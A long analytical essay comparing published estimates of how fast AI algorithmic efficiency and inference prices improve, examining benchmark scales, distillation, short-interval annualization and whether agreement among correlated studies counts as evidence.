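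An unchanged distillation method can produce a better small model each year because the large model it learns from keeps improving. The recurring gain then comes from whatever improves the large models, and much of that is growth in training compute. The price trend therefore depends on continued spending on frontier models. If companies stopped building stronger models, distillation could lower prices only until the small models had learned what they could from the existing ones. A forecaster who multiplies the 3× by the growth in training compute may count some progress twice.

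The evidence for Byrnes's explanation is indirect. Gundlach and colleagues split price declines into fewer active parameters and a lower cost per parameter, and found that cost per parameter changed relatively slowly among the strongest models. Much of the saving at high scores must therefore have come from using fewer active parameters. Distillation would have this effect, but so would mixture-of-experts designs, better architectures, and training a small model on far more text than usual. Separating these causes would require knowing which models were distilled from stronger ones, and developers often don't disclose that.

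### Why another study found 9× to 900×

In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found much faster declines. Whenever a model set a new record on one of six benchmarks, they took its score as a threshold and tracked the lowest price of any model that reached it. Depending on the threshold, prices fell by between 9× per year (halving every 3.8 months) and 900× per year (every 1.2 months), with a median of 50× per year (every 2.1 months). The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell by 40× per year, compared with a raw 5.3× per year for the Pareto sample in *The Price of Progress*.

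Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for the gap. They count the cost of the whole test, their data begin in April 2024, after the earliest and perhaps unusually fast period, and they have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

Using the cost of the whole test instead of the price per token explains only part of the disagreement. Cottier and colleagues left out reasoning models because a price per token is misleading for them. They also checked six of their trends against the full cost of running the test, and the largest difference was between 400× and 200× per year. Token counts matter more in the later study, which includes reasoning models.

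The argument about the early period fits the data poorly. In Cottier and colleagues' results, the fastest declines began after January 2024, and dropping all earlier data raised the median from 50× to 200×. If timing explains the difference between the studies, prices must have fallen unusually fast in 2024 and more slowly in 2025. That is possible, and the LessWrong post, based on prices from mid-2025, also says the overall decline seemed to be slowing.

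The number of models matters because some of the fastest rates come from a few models over a short time. The lowest price of matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on GPQA Diamond fell from $6.00 per million tokens in June 2024 to $0.18 in February 2025, a 33× drop in less than eight months, measured with four models. Continuing at that pace for a full year would give a drop of about 260×, but the data don't cover a full year. Rates over longer periods are lower. The price of matching GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from $60 to $0.07 between November 2021 and October 2024, or about 10× per year.

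The choice of thresholds adds to the difference. Each trend begins with a model that has just set a record and has no rival, so its owner can charge a high price. The first competitors then bring the price down quickly. A regression over all scores includes many models that never had such an advantage. Cottier and colleagues acknowledge that lower profit margins may explain some of the decline, although they found no clear evidence of it. They also made no adjustment for hardware, but this explains little, since dividing 50× by 1.3 still leaves 38×.

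### Prices measured in 2026

Newer studies have not brought the estimates together. The following rates all hold quality fixed, and none of them removes hardware gains:

| Study | Period | What the authors followed | Annual factor | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Since 2023 | Lowest cost of reaching a score | 13× | 3.2 |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | February 2024 to October 2026 | Quality-adjusted token price | 3.4× | 6.7 |
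| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Quality-adjusted token price | 1.7× | 16 |

The fastest rate comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), which covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026) explain in a summary of the work, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that they looked for the cheapest way to reach each score at different times. These are again record-low prices, so the warnings about the Pareto sample apply.

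In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index that covers the whole market. The index combines 64 benchmarks into one capability scale and uses a regression to estimate how the posted price of a given capability changed. That price fell by 0.51 log points per year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 1.7× per year. Half of the change happened in two months, February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini entered the index. Zhu found no fall between January and July 2026. Dividing the overall rate by 1.3 to account for hardware leaves about 1.3× per year, a halving time of almost three years.

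The capability scale is a weak point. Zhu tested nine of the older benchmarks that link earlier models to later ones, and six showed signs that their questions had leaked into training data. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models. But under one common way of handling measurement error, it lowered the rate of decline by 0.40 log points per year, because the index depends on the size of the gaps between models as well as their order. The index also uses list prices, so it misses any growth in discounts.

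*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses a similar index and finds that prices fell 71% per year, more than twice Zhu's rate in log points. Its data start almost a year earlier, so both results could be right if prices fell quickly in 2024 and slowly afterwards. Both studies also find that companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, and that the savings come from new models that offer more for a similar price. Zhu found that the price of a given model fell by only 0.07 log points per year, at which rate it would take ten years to halve.

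Neither index shows that reaching the same result got cheaper, because a newer model may use more tokens to reach it. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish a decline. This does not refute Roodman's 13× figure, because Zhu had token counts from only one point in time and included only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman's cost frontier.

Some widely reported price drops do not hold quality fixed. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the effective price firms pay per token fell by 41% between March and September 2026, based on data from the payments company Ramp. That is a halving time of about 8 months, but some of those firms may have switched to weaker models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median listed price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in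 early 2026. That is a halving time of about 6 months, but the median mixes models of different quality.

Prices in 2026 also complicate the hardware adjustment. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices dropped in the months before October. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices and the cost of renting AI chips moved in opposite directions over the year. A provider that rents its chips may therefore have paid more for the same computation while charging less per token. If so, dividing its prices by 1.3 would remove a saving the provider never had and make algorithmic progress look slower than it was.

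## Repeat the measurement with newer models and other scores

The 8-month halving time for training compute comes from models released before 2024 and from one kind of score, perplexity. If it describes AI progress in general, newer models and other scores should give roughly the same rate. Three studies from late 2025 make it possible to check this. Their main estimates are all faster, ranging from 3.5× to 60× per year, which correspond to halving times of 6.6 and 2 months.

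### Put 38 benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark is a poor tool for measuring a long trend. Early models fail nearly all of it and later ones get nearly everything right, so it separates models well for only a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by joining 38 benchmarks into one scale. The method relies on overlap, since each model in the data had taken at least four of the tests. It gives every model a capability C, gives every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

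score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer then finds the values that best match 1,324 scores from 179 models. To fix the units, the team gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60, for which the formula predicts 83% on WinoGrande, and GPT-5 comes out at 2.65.

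The fit uses no dates and no training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores themselves. The best models gained 0.55 units per year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. To divide this gain between compute and software, Ho and colleagues used

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the capability gained per log point of compute, and b is the quality of a model's methods and data. They estimated k from three families of models, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, by comparing the small and large models within each family. The average was 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 units per year among the leading models, slightly more than half of the total gain. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77 log points, or about 6× per year.

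The estimate of k differs across the three model families. It is 0.18 for Llama and 0.20 for Llama 2, which imply rates of 5× and 4× per year, but 0.12 for Llama 3.1, which implies 20×. The team is suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. With all three families included, the estimates range from 1× to 50× per year.

The paper also analyzes much the same data in other ways:

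| Method | k | Annual factor | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k from all models together | 0.22 | 2.7× (1.1 to 6.5) | 8.4 |
| k from three model families | 0.168 | 6× (1 to 50) | 4.7 |
| Direct comparison of similar models | not used | 10× (2 to 400) | 3.6 |
| Regression on compute and date | about 0.12 | 20× (7 to 40) | 2.8 |

The estimates disagree mostly because they use different values of k. The first method fits one line to all the models. Larger models also tend to be newer, so this fit attributes some of the benefit of better methods to size, which makes k too high and the estimated software progress too slow. The regression in the last row estimates the effects of compute and date together, but compute and date rise together, so their effects are hard to separate. Its k is low, so it attributes more of the gain to software.

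The direct comparison does not use k. It takes models within a capability band 0.3 units wide and tracks the least compute that any of them needed over time. Ten bands had enough models for a trend, and their rates were 2, 2, 3, 5, 10, 10, 20, 40, 300 and 400× per year. The median is 10×, the geometric mean is 15× and the arithmetic mean is 79×. The two fastest bands overlap, so the same few models may account for both rates.

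All of these methods assume that a software improvement saves the same share of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues say they lack the data to test this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* rejects the assumption because much past progress helped large training runs more than small ones.

### A faster rate after 2023

The choice of period matters as much as k. The team looked for a change of pace in its capability scale, and the best fit placed it in April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.35 units per year before then and by 0.69 afterwards. If k is 0.168 and training compute grew by 4.5× per year throughout, the earlier pace implies software progress of 1.8× per year and the later pace implies 13×.

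The break itself is uncertain, because the same detection method found an acceleration in 38% of artificial datasets that contained none, and the historical change fell just short of the team's threshold for reporting one. Newer data also suggest an acceleration, however. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, tracks an index built with the same method. The index has risen by 14 points per year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points per year for models without reasoning.

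The time-horizon estimate of 3.5× per year by Whitfill and colleagues depends on the period it covers in the same way. It uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and has a 95% interval of about 2× to 37×. Whitfill and colleagues say that it closely matches the 2024 estimate from perplexity. But the interval also includes the benchmark-scale estimates of 6×, 10× and 20×, so the match is weak support for any one of these estimates.

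The two studies found similar values of k, but Ho and colleagues get 20× per year from theirs and Whitfill and colleagues get 3.5×. Ho and colleagues found that one unit on their scale corresponds to 3.69 log points of time horizon, so their k of 0.12 for Llama 3.1 is about 0.44 in time-horizon terms. Whitfill and colleagues got 0.454 from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

The estimates differ mainly because they use capability growth from different periods. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or 1.19 log points per year. Dividing by k = 0.454 gives effective compute growth of 2.62 log points per year, about half of which is growth in training compute. Tadepalli uses METR's more recent finding that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or 1.93 log points per year. With the same k, and training compute growing by 4.5× per year, software progress is 2.75 log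 points, or about 16× per year, more than four times the estimate from the longer period.

Time horizons are also a less independent check than they seem. When Whitfill and colleagues estimated k, they inferred the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores. They measured the Llama models' horizons directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

### Lines through the most efficient models

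The fastest of the three estimates comes from Aaron Scher at MIRI, who analyzed models released between 2023 and 2025. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, Scher selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had needed, and fitted a line through them. The slope of the line is the rate at which the required compute fell.

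| Index score reached | Models on the line | Annual factor | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | 11× | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 8.6× | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | 17× | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | 26× | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 17× | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | 2.1× | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | 11× | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 5.7× | 0 |

The median of these rates is 16× per year, a halving time of 2.9 months. Scher also took a weighted average of the logarithms, choosing the weights by judgement, and got 57×, rounded to 60× in the post's title.

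The median is safer than the average, which falls from 57× to 25× if we leave out the line for a score of 45 and keep the other weights. The average also gives no weight to the three highest levels, because each of their lines passes through only two models, but those levels include the two slowest rates in the table. With equal weights for all twelve levels, the average is 30×.

A critic of the post suggested that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had caused the fast rates. Scher reran the analysis without them. The weighted average dropped to 44×, the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still considered the method unreliable because its results vary widely and change with choices that should not matter much.

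Scher does not treat either figure as final. After considering the other literature, Scher expected the compute needed for a given capability to fall by about 20× over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025. Scher therefore predicted that a year later, the most efficient model to reach 65 would need about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The critic disagreed with Scher about how much the trend lines prove, but predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a fall of about 13×, which is within a factor of two of Scher's forecast.

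### How a short gap becomes an absurd rate

The 30,000× in the table comes from extending a fitted line to a full year. The data cover less than seven months, from February to September 2025, and the line falls by a factor of a little over 300 in that time.

An even shorter gap between releases can give a far less plausible rate of progress. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two performed similarly, but GPT-5 used about a fifth of the training compute. If compute requirements fell by a factor of 5 every month, they would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. Ho and colleagues give this example as a warning. The compute differed because the two companies chose to use different amounts, not because methods improved fivefold in a month.

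To annualize a gain measured over *m* months, we raise it to the power 12/m. This magnifies errors as well as gains:

| Time between the models | Annual factor if compute fell 5× | Effect of a twofold error in the compute estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 244,000,000× | 4,096× |
| 6 months | 25× | 4× |
| 12 months | 5× | 2× |
| 24 months | 2.2× | 1.4× |

Twofold errors are easy to make, because most leading companies no longer publish their training compute and outsiders have to estimate it. Choosing the most efficient model at each level makes the problem worse, because models whose compute is underestimated often set records, while those whose compute is overestimated usually drop out of the analysis. Early versions of Scher's work gave much faster rates, such as 200× per year, because the compute estimates for a couple of models were wrong.

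The fall in compute can also look too steep when the first model on a line used much more compute than it needed. Grok 3 starts the line for a score of 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute. OpenAI's o1 had probably reached it earlier, perhaps also with less compute, but it is missing from the data because there was no good estimate of its compute. At the low end of the index, GPT-4 starts the lines for scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20, although it scored 21.5. At least one weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had already passed 5, so starting that line with a model as large as GPT-4 makes the later fall look steeper than it was.

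### Catching up is easier than leading

Scher's lines measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Progress at the frontier is how much improved methods raise the highest capability anyone can reach with a given amount of compute. If the curve relating compute to capability simply moved to the left, the two rates would be the same.

Unlike leaders, followers know that the goal is achievable, may have learned how the leader reached it, and can train on the outputs of the leader's model, which is called distillation. Ho describes the limit of distillation in an article for Epoch AI. Suppose the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation can produce an equally capable model with less compute, but it cannot produce a more capable model from another 10²⁵ FLOP. Catch-up can therefore be fast even if progress at the frontier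 is much slower.

Frontier progress is also harder to observe. Measuring it directly would mean training an old design with today's compute, which hardly anyone pays to do. The 6× figure from the benchmark scale instead relies on k to estimate what extra compute would have achieved. Ho and colleagues also compared models trained with nearly the same amount of compute at different dates. In these comparisons, capability rose by a median of 0.4 units per year, somewhat faster than the 0.3 from their main method, but the results ranged from 0.1 to 1.6.

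A regulator who sets a compute threshold needs the catch-up rate, because a developer only has to match a model that already exists. *The Closing Window* puts this rate at 3× to 60× per year, but the 3× is based on perplexity and leaves out post-training. Someone forecasting what the leading laboratory will build next needs the frontier rate, and 60× would be a poor estimate of it.

Catch-up can also be measured in time. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on its capability index. This lag cannot be converted into a halving time, because the open-weight models may have used as much compute as the closed ones.

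### Do newer models only look more efficient?

Newer models may do well on benchmarks because their developers trained them for those tests. The index Scher used gives a lot of weight to agentic tasks, in which a model uses software tools over many steps. Hardly anyone trained models for such tasks in 2023, and Scher accepts that this favours recent models. But people now use models for these tasks, and Scher thinks it would be no fairer to judge today's models by tests that nobody cares about any more.

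Ho and colleagues looked for signs of such training. They compared 9 benchmarks that AI companies had used in announcements with 10 that the companies had not, all from 2024 or later. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. At a k of 0.168, 0.12 units corresponds to a doubling of training compute. If the whole advantage had appeared within one year, removing it would cut the 6× estimate to about 3×. If it had built up over several years, removing it would lower the estimate much less.

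The test could easily miss a real effect, because it used only 19 benchmarks and because a company can train for a benchmark without announcing its score. Test questions can also leak into training data, and this contamination may grow as more copies of the questions appear online. Scher's critic thought it was probably a small factor, but in the study of AI prices described earlier, Zhu found signs of leaked questions in six of nine older benchmarks.

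Another objection is that these estimates usually ignore the compute that went into a teacher model, as in the DistilBERT example. The main analysis on the benchmark scale leaves out distilled models for this reason. When the team put them back, the rate was about 5× instead of 6×. This is only partly reassuring, because companies often don't disclose distillation or their use of synthetic data, and some models in the main analysis may also have had teachers.

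Scher sees no reason to exclude distilled models from a catch-up rate, because strong models already exist and followers will use them unless the owners prevent it. This is a good argument when the question is how soon others can match a capability, but it does not help with the frontier, where no stronger teacher is available.

Reasoning models raise a different problem, because they can use more inference to make up for less training. One comparison that Scher uses to support the fast rate has this problem. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, the reasoning model Qwen3-30B-A3B scored higher on the index with 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP of training, 11 times less. But it generated about 60 million tokens during the test, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. Scher estimates that the test cost about $38 to run with the newer model and $3.40 with the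 older one, also a factor of 11.

Extra reasoning is not the whole explanation, because the base versions of the two models, before post-training, were very close to each other on a separate set of benchmarks. Scher also argues that catastrophic risk usually depends on whether a model can do something at all. In one study of AI-written cyberattacks, a successful exploit cost only about $24. The critic replied that current models are still far from catastrophically dangerous, and that inference cost does matter for the economically useful tasks they do today. A training rate alone therefore doesn't show the total cost of using AI.

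### Estimates from 2026

Ho's own best guess, in his February 2026 article for Epoch AI, was around 10× per year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. That is a halving time of about 3.6 months, with a range of about 2 to 12 months. He warned that he might give a different number on another day.

Ho's guess is higher than the original 3× partly because it includes post-training, for which there is little public data. He cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained roughly 10× on science and mathematics benchmarks, but a single jump does not establish a yearly rate. He also found a figure of 3× per year in Anthropic's safety policy, where it is labelled an informal estimate and not explained. Targeted training for benchmarks made him only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because he also sees models improve on other tasks.

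Ho also compares two OpenAI models that used the same training compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer model did much better on the general-knowledge test MMLU, which suggests software progress of 2× to 5× per year. This comparison covers five years, so noise affects it much less than it affects comparisons over short gaps, but it depends on one pair of models and one benchmark.

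Gundlach estimates a much slower rate in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a 2026 study of the NanoGPT speedrun. Participants in this competition, which supplied many of the improvements in nanochat, have to reach a fixed prediction error on a fixed collection of text using eight H100 chips. Gundlach estimates that the operations needed fell by a factor of about 30 relative to the original GPT-2 methods. That is 1.6× per year over the seven years from 2019 to 2026. Including a rough allowance for better data and better use of it raises the total to about 300×, or 2.2× per year.

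The annual rate also depends on the period chosen. The competition began in 2024, and a 30-fold gain over two years would be about 5.5× per year. Gundlach uses seven years because the competition started from a copy of a 2019 model, so the early records could draw on improvements that other people had already made. Some of the later gains may come from tricks that work only for this small model. The competition also doesn't test post-training, so its results can't rule out the faster rates found with benchmarks.

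Few estimates of the rate have appeared since then. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of the group's work on the subject, includes several studies from later in 2026 but no new figure for the overall rate. *From AGI to ASI*, published in June, cites the 6× from the benchmark scale but uses 3× in its own calculation. With 6×, its estimate of growth in effective compute would be about 22× per year instead of 11×.

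Tadepalli published the most recent pooled estimate, 0.92 log points (2.5×) per year, in October 2026. It combines older estimates and uses neither Scher's rates nor those from the benchmark scale. The price study gets half the weight. The perplexity fit, the image-recognition fit, and the 2.6× total gain from scale-independent improvements in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* get a sixth each. That 2.6× gain works out to only 0.09 log points per year. Replacing it with the 6× per year from the benchmark scale would raise the pooled rate to 1.20 log points (3.3×) per year, and would raise the ratio that has to exceed 1 for an intelligence explosion from 1.07 to 1.39.

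## Decide whether the agreement is evidence

Agreement between separate measurements can be very strong evidence. In the early twentieth century the physicist Jean Perrin collected about a dozen ways of estimating Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of any substance. The methods drew on phenomena as different as the jiggling of particles in water, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay, but gave similar answers. If molecules did not exist, there would be no reason for the answers to match. The philosopher William Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust when several independent methods lead to it, because a mistake in one method is unlikely to turn up in the others.

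Anson Ho thinks fast software progress has some support of this kind. In his article for Epoch AI, he writes of the fact that different approaches all allow for gains of several times per year, "I doubt that's just a coincidence". Byrnes takes the opposite view of the three familiar numbers near seven months in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He adds in the comments that forecasters should not use a number from a confused method, even if a sound method might happen to give the same one.

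Four tests help to decide between them:

1. **Same quantity.** If both estimates were right, would they have to be equal?
2. **Independent origin.** Do the estimates share people, data or assumptions, so that one mistake could affect them all?
3. **Precision.** How likely was a close match if the true rates were different?
4. **Selection.** Would anyone have published or quoted a different number?

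### Would the numbers have to be equal?

Ho and colleagues' 8-month halving time is for training, while the price study's 7 to 8 months is for inference, and the compute needed for each can fall at a different rate. With N parameters and D training tokens, training takes about 6 × N × D operations, while running the model takes about 2 × N per token. If developers increase N and D in proportion, as the Chinchilla rule recommends, N grows with the square root of training compute. Gundlach and colleagues use the same square-root relation to justify the form of their regression.

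Suppose better methods reduce the training compute for some score by 2.8× in a year, which is the 8-month rate. The number of parameters then falls by a factor of √2.8, or about 1.7, and so does the cost per token. The halving time for running the model is therefore 16 months, twice the halving time for training it. If the 8-month estimate is right, prices fell about twice as fast as this calculation predicts. Distillation, mixture-of-experts designs and better software for serving models could explain the difference.

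The two rates can even move in opposite directions. A developer can train a small model for much longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends. The model then takes more compute to train than a Chinchilla-optimal model of the same quality, but less to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more training compute cuts inference compute roughly tenfold. A company that does this lowers the price of a given score but raises the compute needed to train a model to that score.

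Under the square-root relation, training gains of 3× to 6× per year would produce inference gains of only 1.7× to 2.4×. *From AGI to ASI* does not account for this when it describes inference gains of about 3× per year as "mirroring" those training gains.

Ho and colleagues' estimate and Amodei's guess do better on this test because both concern training. The two should still differ if Amodei's 4× includes cheaper hardware. Multiplying Ho and colleagues' 2.8× by a hardware gain of 1.3× gives about 3.7× per year, which is close to 4×. But this comparison assumes that the average rate for 2012 to 2023 still held when Amodei wrote about "today".

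Studies that measure nearly the same thing agree much less closely. The quality-adjusted price studies from 2026 range from 1.7× to 13× per year. On the scale that combines 38 benchmarks, analyses of nearly the same scores range from 2.7× to 20×. If one underlying rate explained why a training estimate matches a price estimate, the price studies ought to match one another at least as closely.

### Count origins, not citations

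Wimsatt warns that methods can look independent when they aren't, and gives an example from evolutionary biology. A series of mathematical models all implied that natural selection between groups of organisms rarely matters, and biologists treated the agreement as strong support. Michael Wade then found that the models shared simplifying assumptions that made selection between groups look weak.

The estimates of AI efficiency come from a small field, and many of them have a connection to the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues:

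| Estimate | Authors in common with the 2024 study | Shared data or assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 9 months | Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu | The same statistical approach, which the 2024 study adapted for language |
| Price study, 7.1 months | Neil Thompson | Test scores and token counts from Epoch AI; a hardware trend from Robi Rahman, another author of the 2024 study |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Neil Thompson | Epoch AI's trend for the compute of leading models |
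| Combined benchmark scale, 4.7 months | Anson Ho | Compute estimates from Epoch AI |
| MIRI's analysis, 2 months | None | Compute estimates from Epoch AI |
| Amodei's guess, 6 months | None | Amodei probably knew the 8-month figure, since he appears to link to it |

Studies can share an author without sharing an error, and some of these connections matter more than others. The 2024 study does not use the price study's prices, and an error in the price study's hardware trend would not affect the 8-month estimate. The training and price estimates are therefore fairly independent, although they do less well on the test of measuring the same quantity.

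The match between image recognition (9 months) and language (8 months) is weaker evidence, because the two studies use the same approach. If labs' choices about compute distort the language estimate, as Whitfill argues, they could distort the image estimate in the same direction. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) presents the two figures one after the other without mentioning that the studies share a method and two authors.

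Some apparent confirmations do not come from an independent source. Ho and colleagues checked their preferred estimate of 8.4 months numerically. They calculated how much a doubling of compute would lower the error, then how long better methods would take to lower it by the same amount, and got 8.6 months. This is a useful check on the algebra, but it uses the same fitted formula and models, so it would repeat any mistake in either.

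A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra estimates. If the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of ρ, then averaging *n* equally precise estimates is worth as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five estimates are worth 1.7 independent ones, and even a hundred are worth less than two. Nobody has measured the correlation between these studies, so 0.5 is only an illustration.

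Later reports can make one origin look like many:

- *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* takes its 3× per year from the 2024 study alone.
- The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives both "eight months" and "3x", but the 3× is only the 8 months converted into a yearly rate. It then multiplies this out to 27× by the end of 2026.
- Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the next edition of that report, give 2× to 6× per year and cite a single study from 2024. Anson Ho was a member of their writing group.

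All these appearances of 3× count as roughly one piece of evidence. *The Closing Window* better reflects what is known, because its wide range comes from three separate analyses.

Climate scientists face a similar difficulty because research groups borrow ideas and code from one another, and their models simplify some of the same processes. The philosopher Wendy Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, concludes that agreement among today's models does not by itself justify much more confidence in a prediction. Scientists would also need reason to think that the models were much more likely to agree if the prediction was true than if it was false. We can estimate that difference in likelihood for two halving times.

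### How much can a close match show?

Suppose we want to know whether training efficiency and inference efficiency improve at the same rate. The alternative is that the annual factor for inference is three times the factor for training, for example 9× against 3×. The calculation takes four steps:

1. Put both estimates on the log scale. Eight months is 1.04 log points per year, and the price study's 3.22× is 1.17. The difference is 0.13.
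2. Turn each interval into a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. For a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide. The published interval for training, 2 to 22 months, runs from 4.16 log points down to 0.38, so its standard deviation is 3.78 / 3.29, or 1.15. The price study's interval, 1.54× to 6.75×, runs from 0.43 to 1.91, which gives 0.45.
3. Combine them. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of √(1.15² + 0.45²), or 1.23.
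4. Compare how well each hypothesis predicts a difference of 0.13. If the rates are equal, the expected difference is 0. If the factor for inference is three times as large, the expected difference is ln 3, or 1.10.

The ratio of the two likelihoods is

exp( [(0.13 − 1.10)² − 0.13²] / (2 × 1.23²) ) ≈ 1.35

The close match therefore favours equal rates by only about 1.35 to 1. Someone who first gave each hypothesis a 50% chance would now give equal rates 57%.

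The answer depends heavily on which interval we use for the training estimate. The March 2024 preprint gives 5 to 14 months as a 95% interval. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation is only 0.27:

| What we assume about the training rate | Standard deviation of the difference | Support for equal rates | A 50% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, published version: 2 to 22 months | 1.23 | 1.35 to 1 | 57% |
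| Ho and colleagues, preprint: 5 to 14 months | 0.53 | 5.3 to 1 | 84% |
| Exactly 8 months, with no error | 0.45 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The published interval is the better choice, but the narrower one is easier to find because Ho and colleagues still give it on Epoch AI's page about the study. Anyone who starts there will think the match is stronger evidence than it is.

With the published interval, the ratio would have been only 1.5 to 1 even if both studies had given exactly the same rate. The price study also limits the support for equal rates, which would be about 10 to 1 with perfect knowledge of the training rate (last row of the table).

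The normal approximation is rough because a normal distribution is symmetrical, while the published training interval extends 0.66 below the central estimate and 3.12 above it on the log scale. A lognormal distribution, which has a longer tail on one side, fits both ends of the interval. Using that distribution for the training rate, the match favours equal rates by between 2 and 3 to 1, whether the alternative is that inference improves three times as much as training or the reverse. This is stronger than 1.35 to 1, but still weak evidence.

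Central estimates can match even when one of them is too uncertain to support the other. In one check, Ho and colleagues removed every Transformer from the data and fitted the formula to the remaining models. The halving time was 8.8 months, almost the same as the main result in the preprint, but its 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. These data therefore could not show whether methods had improved at all.

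The training and price estimates may even agree too well. If the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1.23, two estimates of the same rate would fall within 0.13 of each other only about 8% of the time. So their closeness is partly luck whichever hypothesis is true, unless the real errors are smaller than the published interval implies or something has pulled the estimates toward each other.

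Errors tend to be larger than researchers report. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old measurements with modern values and found that the modern value lay outside the reported error bars far more often than it should have. In 1941, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended 299,776 kilometres per second for the speed of light, with an error of 4. The modern value is 299,792. If the errors in the training and price estimates were twice as large as reported, the 5.3 to 1 ratio from the preprint's interval would fall to 1.5 to 1.

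### Would a different number have been quoted?

Henrion and Fischhoff also quote Birge's explanation of why measurements cluster, which is that an experimenter whose result is far from the accepted value looks for mistakes and stops once the result is close. This can happen without dishonesty, because the experimenter corrects real mistakes but searches harder for the ones that would move the answer towards the expected number.

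Researchers do publish unexpected results about AI efficiency. MIRI put 60× per year in the title of its analysis. Ho and colleagues reported the widely scattered rates from their direct comparison of similar models, although they called that method "quite unreliable". Zhu published a price trend well below most others. Surprising results seem to have a good chance of being published, so unpublished studies are probably not the main reason the estimates agree.

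Selection can also happen inside a study. Gundlach and colleagues' tables contain eight hardware-adjusted rates for the science and mathematics tests, from 0.85× to 8.17×, and they based their headline on the two close to 3×. The team behind the 2024 language study tried five ways of counting training text, which gave halving times from 1.7 to 6.1 months. Both teams explained their choices and printed the alternatives, and nothing suggests that they chose a result because it was familiar. But the headline figures agree more closely than the full tables do.

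Quotation removes still more of the disagreement, and several numbers become "3×" along the way:

- Ho's list for Epoch AI gives 3× for both the 2024 language study and the time-horizon estimate by Whitfill and colleagues. The unrounded figures are 2.8× and 3.5×, which are 0.22 log points apart. That is more than the gap between the training and price estimates.
- The same list includes the unexplained 3× from Anthropic's safety policy, which is for post-training.
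- *From AGI to ASI* gives 3× per year for image recognition, and cites two papers whose own rates are about 2.5× and 1.68×.
- The 3.1× that Gundlach and colleagues cite in support of their yearly 3× is a two-year gain in accuracy.

Estimates can also agree because of how they were selected. Byrnes picked his three because they look alike, to criticize the conclusion people might draw from them. A dozen estimates contain 220 groups of three, so the numbers in some groups will be close together by chance.

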